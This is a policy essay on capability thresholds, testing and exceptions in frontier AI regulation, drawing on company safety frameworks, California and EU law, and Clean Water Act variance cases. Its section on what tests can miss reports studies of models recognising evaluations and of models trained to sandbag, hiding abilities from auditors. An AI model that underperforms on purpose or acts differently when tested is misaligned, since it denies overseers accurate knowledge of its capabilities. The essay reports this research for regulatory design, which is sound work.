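A capability-based rule starts by specifying something dangerous that a model might do, and for whom. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is at the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is at the "Critical" level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make one without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

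The developer then decides what test result counts as having the capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should agree on this while they design the test, not after the results are in. Suppose a developer recruits 80 biology graduates and sets them a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Half may use the model, and half may use only the tools of 2021. The developer decides beforehand that the model has the capability if it raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. Eight of 40 succeed with the model and four of 40 without it, a gain of 10 points, so the model falls below the threshold. Setting the threshold in advance stops people from moving it afterwards, but the measurement is still imprecise. The margin of error on the gain is about 15 points either way, and halving it would take four times as many graduates.

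At OpenAI, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked" levels below its "Critical Capability Levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an updated post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A framework also has to cover the case where the safeguards aren't ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

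Finally, the developer tests at fixed points, because a model's abilities change during and after training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company relaxed its schedule for full assessments. The interval went from every three months of improvements after training to every six months of such improvements, or each fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Its teams had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of thorough ones.

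Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

Company frameworks assess each danger separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a campaign group, instead counts how many of three general properties a system has to a high degree. The properties are autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks or act in the world without much oversight), generality (a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained the system for), and intelligence (matching human experts at whatever the system does best).

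| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can shut it down |
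| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap |

The institute puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it outperforms every human at one narrow task. GPT-3 is also in tier 1, for its generality, and OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2 because it combines generality with expert-level reasoning. A developer's revenue does not affect the tier. The top tier depends on compute rather than capability and, unusually, counts the compute used to run a system.

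Counting the three properties makes them interchangeable. A narrow system that designed viruses better than any expert would be strong only in intelligence, so it would need an audit, while a general chatbot with expert knowledge would need a numerical limit on its risk. That ordering suits the institute's main concern, people losing control of AI, better than it suits misuse.

A system's tier also depends on how people set it up. If a company gives o3 a set of tools and lets it work unsupervised for hours, it arguably becomes strong in autonomy and moves to tier 3 with no change to its weights. Developers now sell many of their leading models as agents for this kind of work. Tier 3 requires a mathematical proof that nobody can yet produce for a large neural network, so it would amount to a ban for now. The institute hopes that AI will soon write provable programs that could be used instead.

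It also defends the numerical limit in tier 2 by citing American nuclear plants, which it says must show a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. The precedent is weaker than it claims, because the legal standard for those plants, "adequate protection", has no numerical threshold.

### The SB 1047 veto and the danger of small models

The argument for basing requirements on a model's capabilities is that the harm it could cause depends on what it can do. A stolen model is equally useful to the thief whether its developer earned $4 million or $4 billion last year.

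Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed California's earlier safety bill (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. The objection about small models supports rules based on capability, but the one about settings supports rules for particular uses, because testing a model's abilities doesn't reveal where people will use it.

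As a reason for a veto, the danger of small models is a strange one. If they may be as dangerous as large ones, then the bill covered too few models, and the remedy would be to add the rest. The veto left all of them uncovered. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold and gives its heaviest duties to companies with high revenue, so his objection applies to his own law. (He might answer that a disclosure law promises the public less than SB 1047 did.)

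Requirements based on training compute or general capabilities can miss dangerous specialised models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that AI tools built for a single biological task generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more to what they can do. The state laws cover only general-purpose models, so they don't apply to a biological design tool, however much compute was used to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks.

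Compute thresholds can also miss capable small general-purpose models. Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, among the frontier models of March 2025. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion tokens of training text to reach the EU's threshold and 520 trillion to reach the American one. The second figure is far more than anyone was using at the time, so QwQ-32B fell far short of California's legal definition of a "frontier model", although the state's own advisers had called it frontier.

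How long the leading companies stay ahead also matters. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming processor matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. Both estimates are more than a year old and rest on general benchmarks, so dangerous abilities could spread faster or slower. But if the lag is close to these estimates, safeguards that bind only the leading companies provide just months of protection.

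A capability rule would apply to the next developer as soon as its model reached the same capability threshold. It would also cover strong models built with techniques that keep them under a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four such techniques: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computing on each answer. To detect capabilities gained through the last technique, the tester would have to use as much computing per answer as an attacker might.

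It is less clear what should happen when an open-weight model tests positive for a dangerous capability. Users who hold the weights can remove a filter, so the developer might have to strip dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights private. A legislature that adopts capability thresholds will probably face disputes over what to require in these cases.

### What tests can miss

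A developer learns a model's abilities only during and after training. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law therefore can't sensibly impose some duties, such as careful handling of training data, on developers who learn only after the model is finished that the law covers them. People have tried to forecast capabilities, but Heim and Koessler judge the forecasts highly unreliable.

It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability. If testers try 300 times to get dangerous help and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, an attacker could expect ten successes in 1,000 attempts. This assumes the attacker's methods are no better than the testers'. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a great deal, and users keep finding ways to get better results from a model after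 its release. It therefore matters that five of the twelve company frameworks had no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in it, but doesn't mean that it will.

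One worry is that a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably work out which ones. Further training on a single correct example brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so they also appeared to be sandbagging. Because the sandbagging models had been trained to underperform, the study is evidence about detection, not about how often models sandbag on their own. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the subjects for which the company is still developing threat models and tests.

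Careful testing can also end without an answer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Legislators have to decide in advance how the law will treat such a result. The safer default is probably to treat the model as having reached the threshold, with the developer free to produce better evidence, because otherwise developers would benefit from testing badly. This could put many strong models in the top tier, since it is hard to prove that an ability is absent. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for its own models in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

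### Developers that set and mark their own tests

Under a capability rule, a developer's tier would depend on a test that the developer usually chooses, runs and interprets itself, whereas revenue figures appear in audited accounts.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against letting regulated companies decide alone whether a law covers them, citing evidence from New York City. The city requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but leaves each employer to judge whether its tool falls under the law. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke the law and how many had honestly concluded that it didn't apply to them.

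The frontier companies do at least test their models, but their thresholds change. Anthropic changed its policy four times between its rewrite of February 2026 and July, and three of those changes revised a capability threshold. The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, a doubled rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. The test is less clear if progress from other sources slows by half and AI tools make up the difference, because research then goes twice as fast as it would without AI but no faster than before. In July the company specified that this would not count, and conceded that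 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Such revisions can be honest, and a rule that nobody may correct would be worse. The problem is that a developer can revise its own requirements just before they apply. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it put that level into effect for the first time. It explained that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from tricks that unlock a model for many users than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but a licensed factory could not relax its own requirements on such grounds the week before an inspection.

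The law currently lets developers define their own thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. The EU's code of practice is stricter and requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Companies have mostly fitted these duties around their existing practices. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May that applies parts of its existing policy to the Californian and European requirements.

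In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that lawmakers start with general principles and make the rules more specific over time, because developers are best placed to invent safety practices and regulators are better at judging a practice than at designing one. But they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so their proposal depends on close oversight by regulators and outside parties. For capability tests, this suggests that the developer should propose the test, the regulator should approve the test and the pass mark before anyone sees results, and someone else should run or repeat it.

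Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can check the results. Heim and Koessler consider capabilities much harder to verify than compute, because a checker may have to rerun the whole evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, since outsiders can reproduce a test, while confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines. Access to the model explains most of the disagreement. Anyone can rerun a test on an open-weight model, but for a closed model the checker needs the developer's cooperation, which a law would have to compel.

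### Compute decides who tests, results decide who adds safeguards

Heim and Koessler use both compute and test results to set requirements, because compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, and tests are more informative but expensive and open to dispute. Every developer with a model above a compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model. The results then determine which developers must add safeguards. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing the threshold triggers only cheap and reversible duties. For instance, a developer might have to secure its model's weights as a precaution during testing, but could relax that security if the model proved harmless.

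Environmental regulators screen contaminated sites in much the same way. They first check whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. Bommasani and colleagues also think compute works best as a first filter, and *Beyond Training* takes the same position. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds a stage in which estimates of the probability of harm inform decisions. Heim and Koessler consider such estimates the ideal measure in principle, but still too immature to be the sole basis for a decision.

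The design works only if the baseline requires every developer to test its models, because an exempt developer can stay in the lower tier by not testing. Suppose 50 models cross the compute threshold and ten of them are dangerous. The tests detect 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. If every developer tests, eight dangerous models get safeguards, two don't, and four harmless models get safeguards they didn't need. Now suppose the law exempts smaller developers from testing, and they built half of the dangerous models. Only four dangerous models get safeguards and six don't, although the tests are as accurate as before.

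None of SB 53's baseline duties requires a smaller frontier developer to test its models. A developer that never tests can truthfully say it knows of no dangerous ability in its model, and its first duty to tell the state about a danger may not arise until after somebody has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act would have the same gap in its lowest tier.

The EU comes closest to the combined design, because it requires developers of any size to evaluate models above its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the code of practice could and should then vary the safeguards with the results, which would make the EU's stricter tier work like the testing baseline described here. The code's capability-based risk tiers partly do this.

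Testing every frontier model would impose some cost on smaller developers, because thorough evaluations take a lot of work. A law could limit that cost by requiring a short standard screen for every model and a full evaluation only for models that come near a capability threshold. A public testing body could run the screen, which would also avoid relying on developers to assess their own models.

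The filter would still let a model like QwQ-32B through untested. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. By the same reasoning, if the first threshold triggers only a screening test, lawmakers can set it well below 10^26 FLOP. They could also let benchmark results trigger the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. These benchmarks cost little to run, and a regulator could run them itself on any open-weight model the day it is released. Specialised biological tools would need a separate rule because neither measure would catch them.

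### Models used only inside the company

Many frameworks and laws tie the timing of their duties to a model's release, which leaves a gap if a company uses the model internally first. A developer might finish training a model in January, use it to write code and run experiments for eight months, and release it in September. By the time of a test just before release, thieves could already have stolen the weights, and the model could already have interfered with the company's own systems. Staff also tend to face fewer restrictions than customers do.

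The companies have begun to deal with this themselves. Google DeepMind previously reviewed its safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before external launches. According to Flynn and colleagues, it now also does this for large internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for advanced AI research. Anthropic says it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those in its published analyses. Because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, a danger it overlooks would not trigger the deadline.

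In California, only large developers have to report on internal use, so a smaller one can run an unreleased model indefinitely without publishing anything about it. A capability rule can cover such models by tying test dates to training, for example at the end of the main training run and after each large improvement, and by treating wide internal use as a form of deployment. OpenAI's Critical level already requires safeguards whether or not the company means to release the model.

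### When an equally capable model is already public

Suppose a developer's model crosses a capability threshold for biological weapons months after an equally capable open-weight model was released. Safeguards on the new model may seem pointless, since anyone it refuses can download the other one, and the developer would like the requirement for them dropped.

Whether a rival's release can affect if a model crosses a capability threshold depends on how the threshold defines the help a model provides. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Under these definitions, a rival's release does not affect whether a model has crossed the threshold. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which a model that only matches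 a publicly available one presumably would not.

Risk can build up unnoticed if the law compares each new model with the best one already public. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 per cent with the tools of 2021, and the law requires safeguards on any model that adds at least 0.5 percentage points. If each new model adds 0.2 points over the best public model before it, none will ever need safeguards, even though the chance reaches 3 per cent after ten releases. If the law instead compared each model with the tools of 2021, the third would need safeguards because it adds 0.6 points.

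Still, regulators should take account of what is public. If criminals can already download equivalent weights, heavy spending to stop them from stealing another set protects very little, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The threshold should therefore stay fixed, but a regulator could lift a particular safeguard after finding that it no longer prevents anything. The regulator would need evidence about the dangerous ability itself, because two models with the same general score may differ a lot in virology. Developers shouldn't make this finding themselves. Anthropic allows itself to consider rivals' models when deciding whether to go ahead. Its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the comparison, but both are part of Anthropic.

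Relief of this kind should never extend to testing. The public model may have been the most capable in the world when its developer released it, and the next one will be more capable. A developer that stopped testing because its last model was not unusually capable would have no way to know when a later one was.

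## Exceptions granted to individual developers

Whatever requirements a legislature sets, some developer will ask for an exception. American water law has the most useful record of similar requests. The Clean Water Act sets two levels of strictness and allows variances from each on different grounds, and the Supreme Court has ruled on those grounds twice.

### Two levels of water pollution control

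The Act gave existing factories and mines two deadlines. By July 1977, each plant had to meet limits based on the "best practicable" technology then available. By 1983, a date Congress later pushed back, it had to meet generally tighter limits based on the "best available" technology that was economically achievable for its industry. Every plant faced both levels in turn, whereas an AI law assigns companies to different tiers. But the first level works like a baseline because it is the least that any plant must do, and the second adds to it as a stricter tier does.

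The EPA sets the first level by averaging the performance of well-run plants in each industry. It compares the total cost with the pollution that the limit would remove. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's main sponsor in the Senate, said the agency should reject a further cut in pollution only where the cost was "wholly out of proportion" to the gain. The agency bases the second level on the industry's best performer, and it considers cost but doesn't have to weigh it against the benefits.

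Section 301(c), in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, lets the EPA relax the second level for a single plant if its owner can't afford the best available technology. The owner must show that the relaxed limit represents the most technology it can afford, and that the plant will still make reasonable further progress towards ending its pollution.

Suppose the first-level limit is 40 kilograms of a pollutant a day and the second-level limit is 10. At every plant, spending $600,000 a year cuts the discharge to 60 kilograms a day, $1 million cuts it to 40, $2 million to 25, and $4 million to 10.

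| Plant | Most it can spend a year | Lowest discharge it can afford | Limit after any relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| B | $2 million | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| C | $600,000 | 60 kg | No relief below the first level, so 40 kg at most |

Plant B gets a limit two and a half times as high as A's, and the public accepts 15 extra kilograms a day to keep it open. Plant C must find another $400,000 a year or close. Even cutting its discharge to 40 kilograms a day may not be enough after the second deadline, because the House managers of the bill said that a plant granted relief still had to do better than the first level. If relief depended only on what each plant could afford, the three plants would discharge a total of 95 kilograms a day. Because the first level caps each plant's discharge, they discharge at most 75.

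### A plant that can't pay

In 1977 the EPA issued first-level limits for coal mines and for quarries that produce crushed stone, sand and gravel. A plant could get a variance by showing that compliance would cost it far more than it cost the plants the agency had studied. For example, a quarry could apply if its odd layout made treatment five times as expensive as normal. A plant couldn't get a variance just because it was unable to pay the normal cost.

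The producers sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit agreed with them. It reasoned that if the stricter level took into account what an owner could afford, the easier level had to be at least as flexible. The D.C. Circuit had ruled the other way in *Weyerhaeuser v. Costle*, a 1978 case about paper mills. It held that one operator's inability to afford the cost did not by itself require an exception, since Congress and the EPA had both expected some plants to close.

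All eight justices who took part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980) rejected the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, although it does seem odd to forgive a company for missing a hard target and close it for missing an easy one. Relief from the stricter level allows some extra pollution, and the Court thought this was acceptable only once plants had reached the minimum.

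Part of the argument rests on the wording of Section 301(c), which mentions only the second level. The section also requires "further progress", which makes sense only if there is an earlier standard to progress from, and no standard comes before the first level.

The first level was meant to cut an industry's total pollution, so it had to prohibit what the dirtiest plants were doing. A variance for owners who couldn't afford to change would have let those plants carry on. The EPA had also already compared the industry's costs, including those of poor owners, with the benefits and found the limit worthwhile. Excusing a poor owner would undo that calculation, in the Court's words, "only because the costs happened to fall on one particular operator".

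Congress had a government report predicting that the first level would close 200 to 300 plants. Senator Gaylord Nelson warned that powerful interests would use economic variances to get so many exemptions that the standards would become meaningless. Congress gave small businesses access to cheap loans instead. It also told the EPA to investigate claims that a limit would force a plant to close or lay off workers, and to publish its findings, but the investigation couldn't lead to a looser limit. One congressman said that too many companies used the rules as an excuse for changes they were going to make anyway.

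The industry did have one good argument, that an agency ignoring a quarry owner's finances may never count the jobs a town loses when the quarry closes. The Court saw "some merit" in this. But it rejected the Fourth Circuit's approach, which allowed relief for owners who lacked money whether or not a closure would harm anyone else.

The Court held only that the Act didn't require the EPA to consider an individual plant's financial means at the first level, and it deferred to the agency's reading. It didn't have to decide whether the EPA could have chosen to consider them. Section 301(c) doesn't expressly forbid relief below the first level. The Court inferred that limit from the phrase about further progress and from the bill's history. A neighbouring clause, which covers ammonia, chlorine and a few other pollutants, does state the limit. The New Mexico Environment Department's *NPDES Variances*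 (2024), a guide to discharge permits, lists compliance with the first level among that clause's conditions. An AI law should state the limit explicitly, as that clause does.

### A plant in the wrong category

The EPA writes limits for whole industries from incomplete information. For electroplating, it identified about 500 plants, got answers from about 200, visited 82, and based its limits on the 25 it considered representative. A plant unlike any of the 25 could easily get a limit that made no sense for it.

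A plant can be granted a variance from the EPA's limits for "fundamentally different factors". eCFR's *Criteria and Standards for Determining Fundamentally Different Factors*, the federal rules as they stood in August 2026, requires the applicant to show that something about the plant, such as its wastewater, equipment or available land, differs fundamentally from what the EPA considered. The applicant must also show that compliance would either cost wholly out of proportion to what the agency had in mind or do much more environmental damage of some other kind. Inability to pay and the condition of the local river are not grounds for a variance. A variance can tighten a limit as well as loosen it, and any interested person may request one.

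In 1977 Congress barred the EPA from "modifying" its requirements for toxic pollutants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this ended such variances for toxic pollutants. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1985).

The majority reasoned that an agency granting this kind of variance is admitting that it drew a category badly, not excusing anyone from a correct requirement. With full information, the agency would have put the plant in its own subcategory. The EPA could create a subcategory for a single plant by issuing a new rule, so the majority saw little reason to object if the agency reached the same result through a variance, particularly when it had thousands of plants to sort under court-ordered deadlines.

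Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the two routes don't lead to the same result. When the EPA makes a rule for a subcategory, it has to look at all the plants in it and base the stricter level on the best of them, whereas it looks only at the applicant when it considers a variance.

Suppose five plants share an unusual process, and their existing equipment can cut daily discharges to 12, 20, 24, 28 and 30 kilograms. A rule would set the limit for all five at the best performer's 12 kilograms, for a total of 60. Five separate variances could instead set each plant's limit at the level it can already reach, for a total of 114. Four of the plants would then have limits looser than the best performance and no reason to buy better equipment, so nobody would have much reason to develop any.

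Marshall seems right about this. The majority answered that the EPA may grant these variances only to plants that belong in a category of their own. But the agency had no procedure for checking whether other plants were in the same position, so it couldn't easily tell whether a plant met that condition.

He made a further point that matters more for AI than it did for electroplating. Exceptions, he wrote, are inappropriate "where small errors could lead to irreversible or catastrophic results". His example was a river in which fish survive up to a certain level of organic waste and die just above it. An official who grants one exception too many there has lost the fish, however reasonable each exception looked. (Justice O'Connor joined most of the dissent but not this part, which she thought unnecessary to the case.)

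### How often plants got relief

Very few plants received a variance for fundamentally different factors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, 50 of 4,000 major industrial dischargers under first-level limits had applied by 1977, and two had succeeded. By 1984 the EPA had granted four to plants that discharge directly into rivers, lakes or the sea. It had granted none to plants that discharge into public sewers, and about 40 of their requests were still pending.

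So Senator Nelson's fear did not come true for this variance. *Role of FDF variances in implementing the Clean Water Act*, a commentary on the 1985 case, concluded that the Court had got the law wrong but that the decision posed no grave threat to water quality. The numbers fit that assessment of the threat, but they are weaker evidence about variances in general, because this one had a demanding test and excluded the most common excuse. A variance that any struggling company could claim might have attracted far more than 50 applicants. The count also leaves out relief under section 301(c), which does take an owner's means into account.

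The procedure also favoured refusal. Under rules archived by the EPA (2020), a state permit office may refuse a request of this kind by itself, but it can't approve one and must instead send it to the federal agency.

In 1987 Congress wrote the variance into the Act for the stricter level and for plants that discharge into sewers. It allowed the variance for toxic pollutants as well, which settled the question before the Court in the majority's favour. But it narrowed the grounds and the procedure:

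- the fundamental difference must lie in something other than cost;
- the applicant must rely on information it gave the EPA while the agency was writing the limit, or had no reasonable chance to give then;
- the applicant has 180 days from the date of the limit to apply, and the EPA has 180 days to decide;
- the plant must obey the ordinary limit while it waits;
- the new limit may be no looser than the difference justifies.

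The EPA must also charge applicants for the cost of reviewing their requests and report to Congress on the status of those requests. The reports were due every six months at first and have been due every two years since a 1995 amendment. The federal regulations still list compliance cost among the factors an applicant may raise, but the statute overrides them for the stricter level. So cost can count only at the first level, which the 1987 clause doesn't cover.

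Chemical companies had to obey the limits while the EPA considered their applications, and they complained that it was slow. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1989) reports that a federal appeals court said it had no jurisdiction to hurry the agency or to suspend the limits in the meantime.

Even when an agency applies a minimum standard strictly, the legislature can make exceptions to it. The Supreme Court refused to make the EPA relax its minimum for plants that could not afford to meet it, but Congress later let the agency relax it for specific plants. One clause of the U.S. Code allows weaker limits on organic waste and acidity, even at the first level, for plants that discharge into deep ocean water, but only if they hold one of two permits identified by number. Another gave the city of San Diego 180 days in 1994 to apply for relief from sewage treatment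 rules, although the deadline for other cities had passed in 1982. Both clauses set serious conditions. The two plants had to spend at least 250,000 dollars a year for ten years on pollution-control research, and San Diego had to build a system to reclaim its waste water.

### Relief in AI laws

AI laws contain a few arrangements similar to variances. Some change only how a developer shows that it has met a requirement, while others change what it has to do about a danger. The two kinds are harder to separate than in water law. A factory that stops filing reports may still be running its filters, but reporting is most of what a disclosure law such as SB 53 requires.

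The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", should be able to comply in simplified ways, such as through an exemption from some reporting commitments. The exemption reduces only paperwork, since a small provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess and mitigate that risk under Article 55 of the AI Act. But the AI Office relies on providers' reports to judge whether the mitigation is adequate, so inadequate mitigation is harder to detect when a provider reports less. Letting small providers submit a shorter report would be better than exempting them from submitting one.

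Under the EU's usual definition, a company with fewer than 250 staff counts as small or medium-sized if its annual turnover is no more than 50 million euros, however much it has raised from investors. A laboratory with 200 employees, 4 million dollars in revenue and 3 billion dollars in AI spending over three years could therefore qualify, even though it could pay for every report in the code many times over. Section 301(c) would not grant it an exception, because exceptions under that section depend on what the owner can afford, not on the company's size.

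The code sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. The developer has to compare the two models on the kinds of harm they might cause, their benchmark results, and any known differences in design or safeguards that could raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer may skip the independent outside evaluation, among other things.

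That concession can reduce protection, because an outside evaluator might have found a danger the developer missed. But the ground for it is good. Like the variance for fundamentally different factors, it depends on facts about what is being regulated, not on the developer's finances. A company that releases a slightly smaller version of a well-tested model probably shouldn't have to pay for the whole examination again. The weakness is that a signatory to the code makes the comparison itself and the AI Office can object later, whereas in water law the applicant had to persuade the EPA first. Letting outsiders check a random sample of these comparisons would be a modest improvement.

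Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

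California's clause would let frontier developers meet a baseline duty, incident reporting, by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. It isn't really a variance, since every frontier developer can use it on the same terms without showing hardship. Its main effect is that a company files one report where it might have filed two. However, the federal standard need not require a report to the state, so California officials might hear of an incident late or not at all. The word "substantially" also leaves some room for interpretation. A federal deadline of 72 hours would clearly qualify, but one of 20 days would be disputed. Congress has not yet passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI, so the clause currently matters mainly as a model for other states.

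The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act go further than any of these. They took effect in July, and the National Law Review reported that month that they postpone the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. No company had to show that it needed the extra time. The delay covers every company, which at least makes it fair between competitors, but people assessed by the first group of systems will wait sixteen months longer for protection, because those duties had been due in August 2026. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 also offered small mid-caps the simplified technical documentation that smaller companies already had, which is a paperwork change. The duties on general-purpose models, including those in the stricter tier, remain in force.

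### When a variance leaves the baseline intact

The start-up that has no investigator wants sixty days instead of fifteen to report a serious incident. On the reasoning of *Crushed Stone*, the regulator should refuse. The deadline is part of the baseline, the start-up faces the ordinary burden of meeting it, and the legislature presumably knew that some small companies would struggle.

A regulator that refuses an exception could still address the start-up's hardship while keeping the duty in place. It could accept a short notice within fifteen days, stating which model was involved and what seems to have happened, and a full account by day sixty. The state would still be warned in time to act. The state could also lend the start-up an investigator, much as Congress offered loans to small businesses.

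A variance can be more generous in the stricter tier if the law never allows relief from the baseline duties. This works in water law, but the first level of requirements there was demanding, and the baseline in an American AI law requires much less. If California let a large developer drop to the baseline, the company could give up its entire safety framework and still comply by publishing half a page about languages and intended uses. An AI law therefore also needs the other half of section 301(c), which makes the applicant do as much as it can. A company that can't afford outside audits of four models this year might get them for only the two most capable, but it shouldn't be allowed to skip them all.

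A developer that applies for an exception should have to prove its case, and any doubt should count against the developer. A regulator can rarely find out on its own what a safeguard would cost a developer or how a new model differs from the last. If the regulator had to prove that an exception was dangerous, it would face the same burden of proof that held back water officials before 1972.

The requirement should also stay in force while the regulator considers the request. Suppose a requirement costs 3 million dollars a year, a decision takes 180 days, and an application costs 100,000 dollars to prepare. If filing suspends the requirement, a developer saves about 1.5 million dollars in compliance costs even if it is certain to lose, so every developer would apply. If the requirement stays in force, applying is worth the price only when the developer has a reasonable chance of winning. A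 pause may be justified where compliance can't be undone, such as publishing a technical detail that would help attackers, but the regulator should have to grant it expressly.

To address Marshall's objection, the regulator should also publish each request and ask whether other developers are in the same position before it grants relief. Suppose a rule requires every incident report to include records from the user accounts involved. The developer of an open-weight model can't comply, because people run the model on their own machines and have no accounts with the developer. Every open-weight developer has this problem. A variance would be a natural response, but if each developer gets its own, one might agree to monitor public reports of misuse every day and another might promise only to look occasionally. A new rule for all of them could require what the most careful one already does.

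The EPA could justify going plant by plant because the rules in one case alone covered some 4,800 crushed-stone sites and 6,000 coal sites. A regulator of frontier AI will have perhaps a few dozen developers and can ask them all. But having so few companies also supports individual exceptions, since more of them may truly be one of a kind.

Publication also lets people count requests and grants, and without such a count nobody could have tested Senator Nelson's prediction. An AI regulator should publish each decision with its reasons and a running total, and hold back only details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. The process should also be open to people who want stricter requirements. Under the water rules, any interested person can argue that a plant is different in a way that justifies a stricter limit. A researcher who finds that one model is unusually easy to turn to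 cyberattacks should be able to make that argument to an AI regulator. The American texts contain no such procedure.

Every variance should expire. The Act limits the relief for its two ocean dischargers to five years, with one possible renewal, and the New Mexico Environment Department notes that plants with relief from limits on hot-water discharges must apply again with each new permit. Five years would be far too long for AI. Relief for a model should end when the developer releases a more capable one or substantially changes the old one, and in any case within a year or so. The EPA may also end the relief for either ocean discharger if the surrounding water gets worse, even if it can't show that the plant is the cause. AI regulators should have a similar power, because warning signs may appear long before anyone can trace them to one company.

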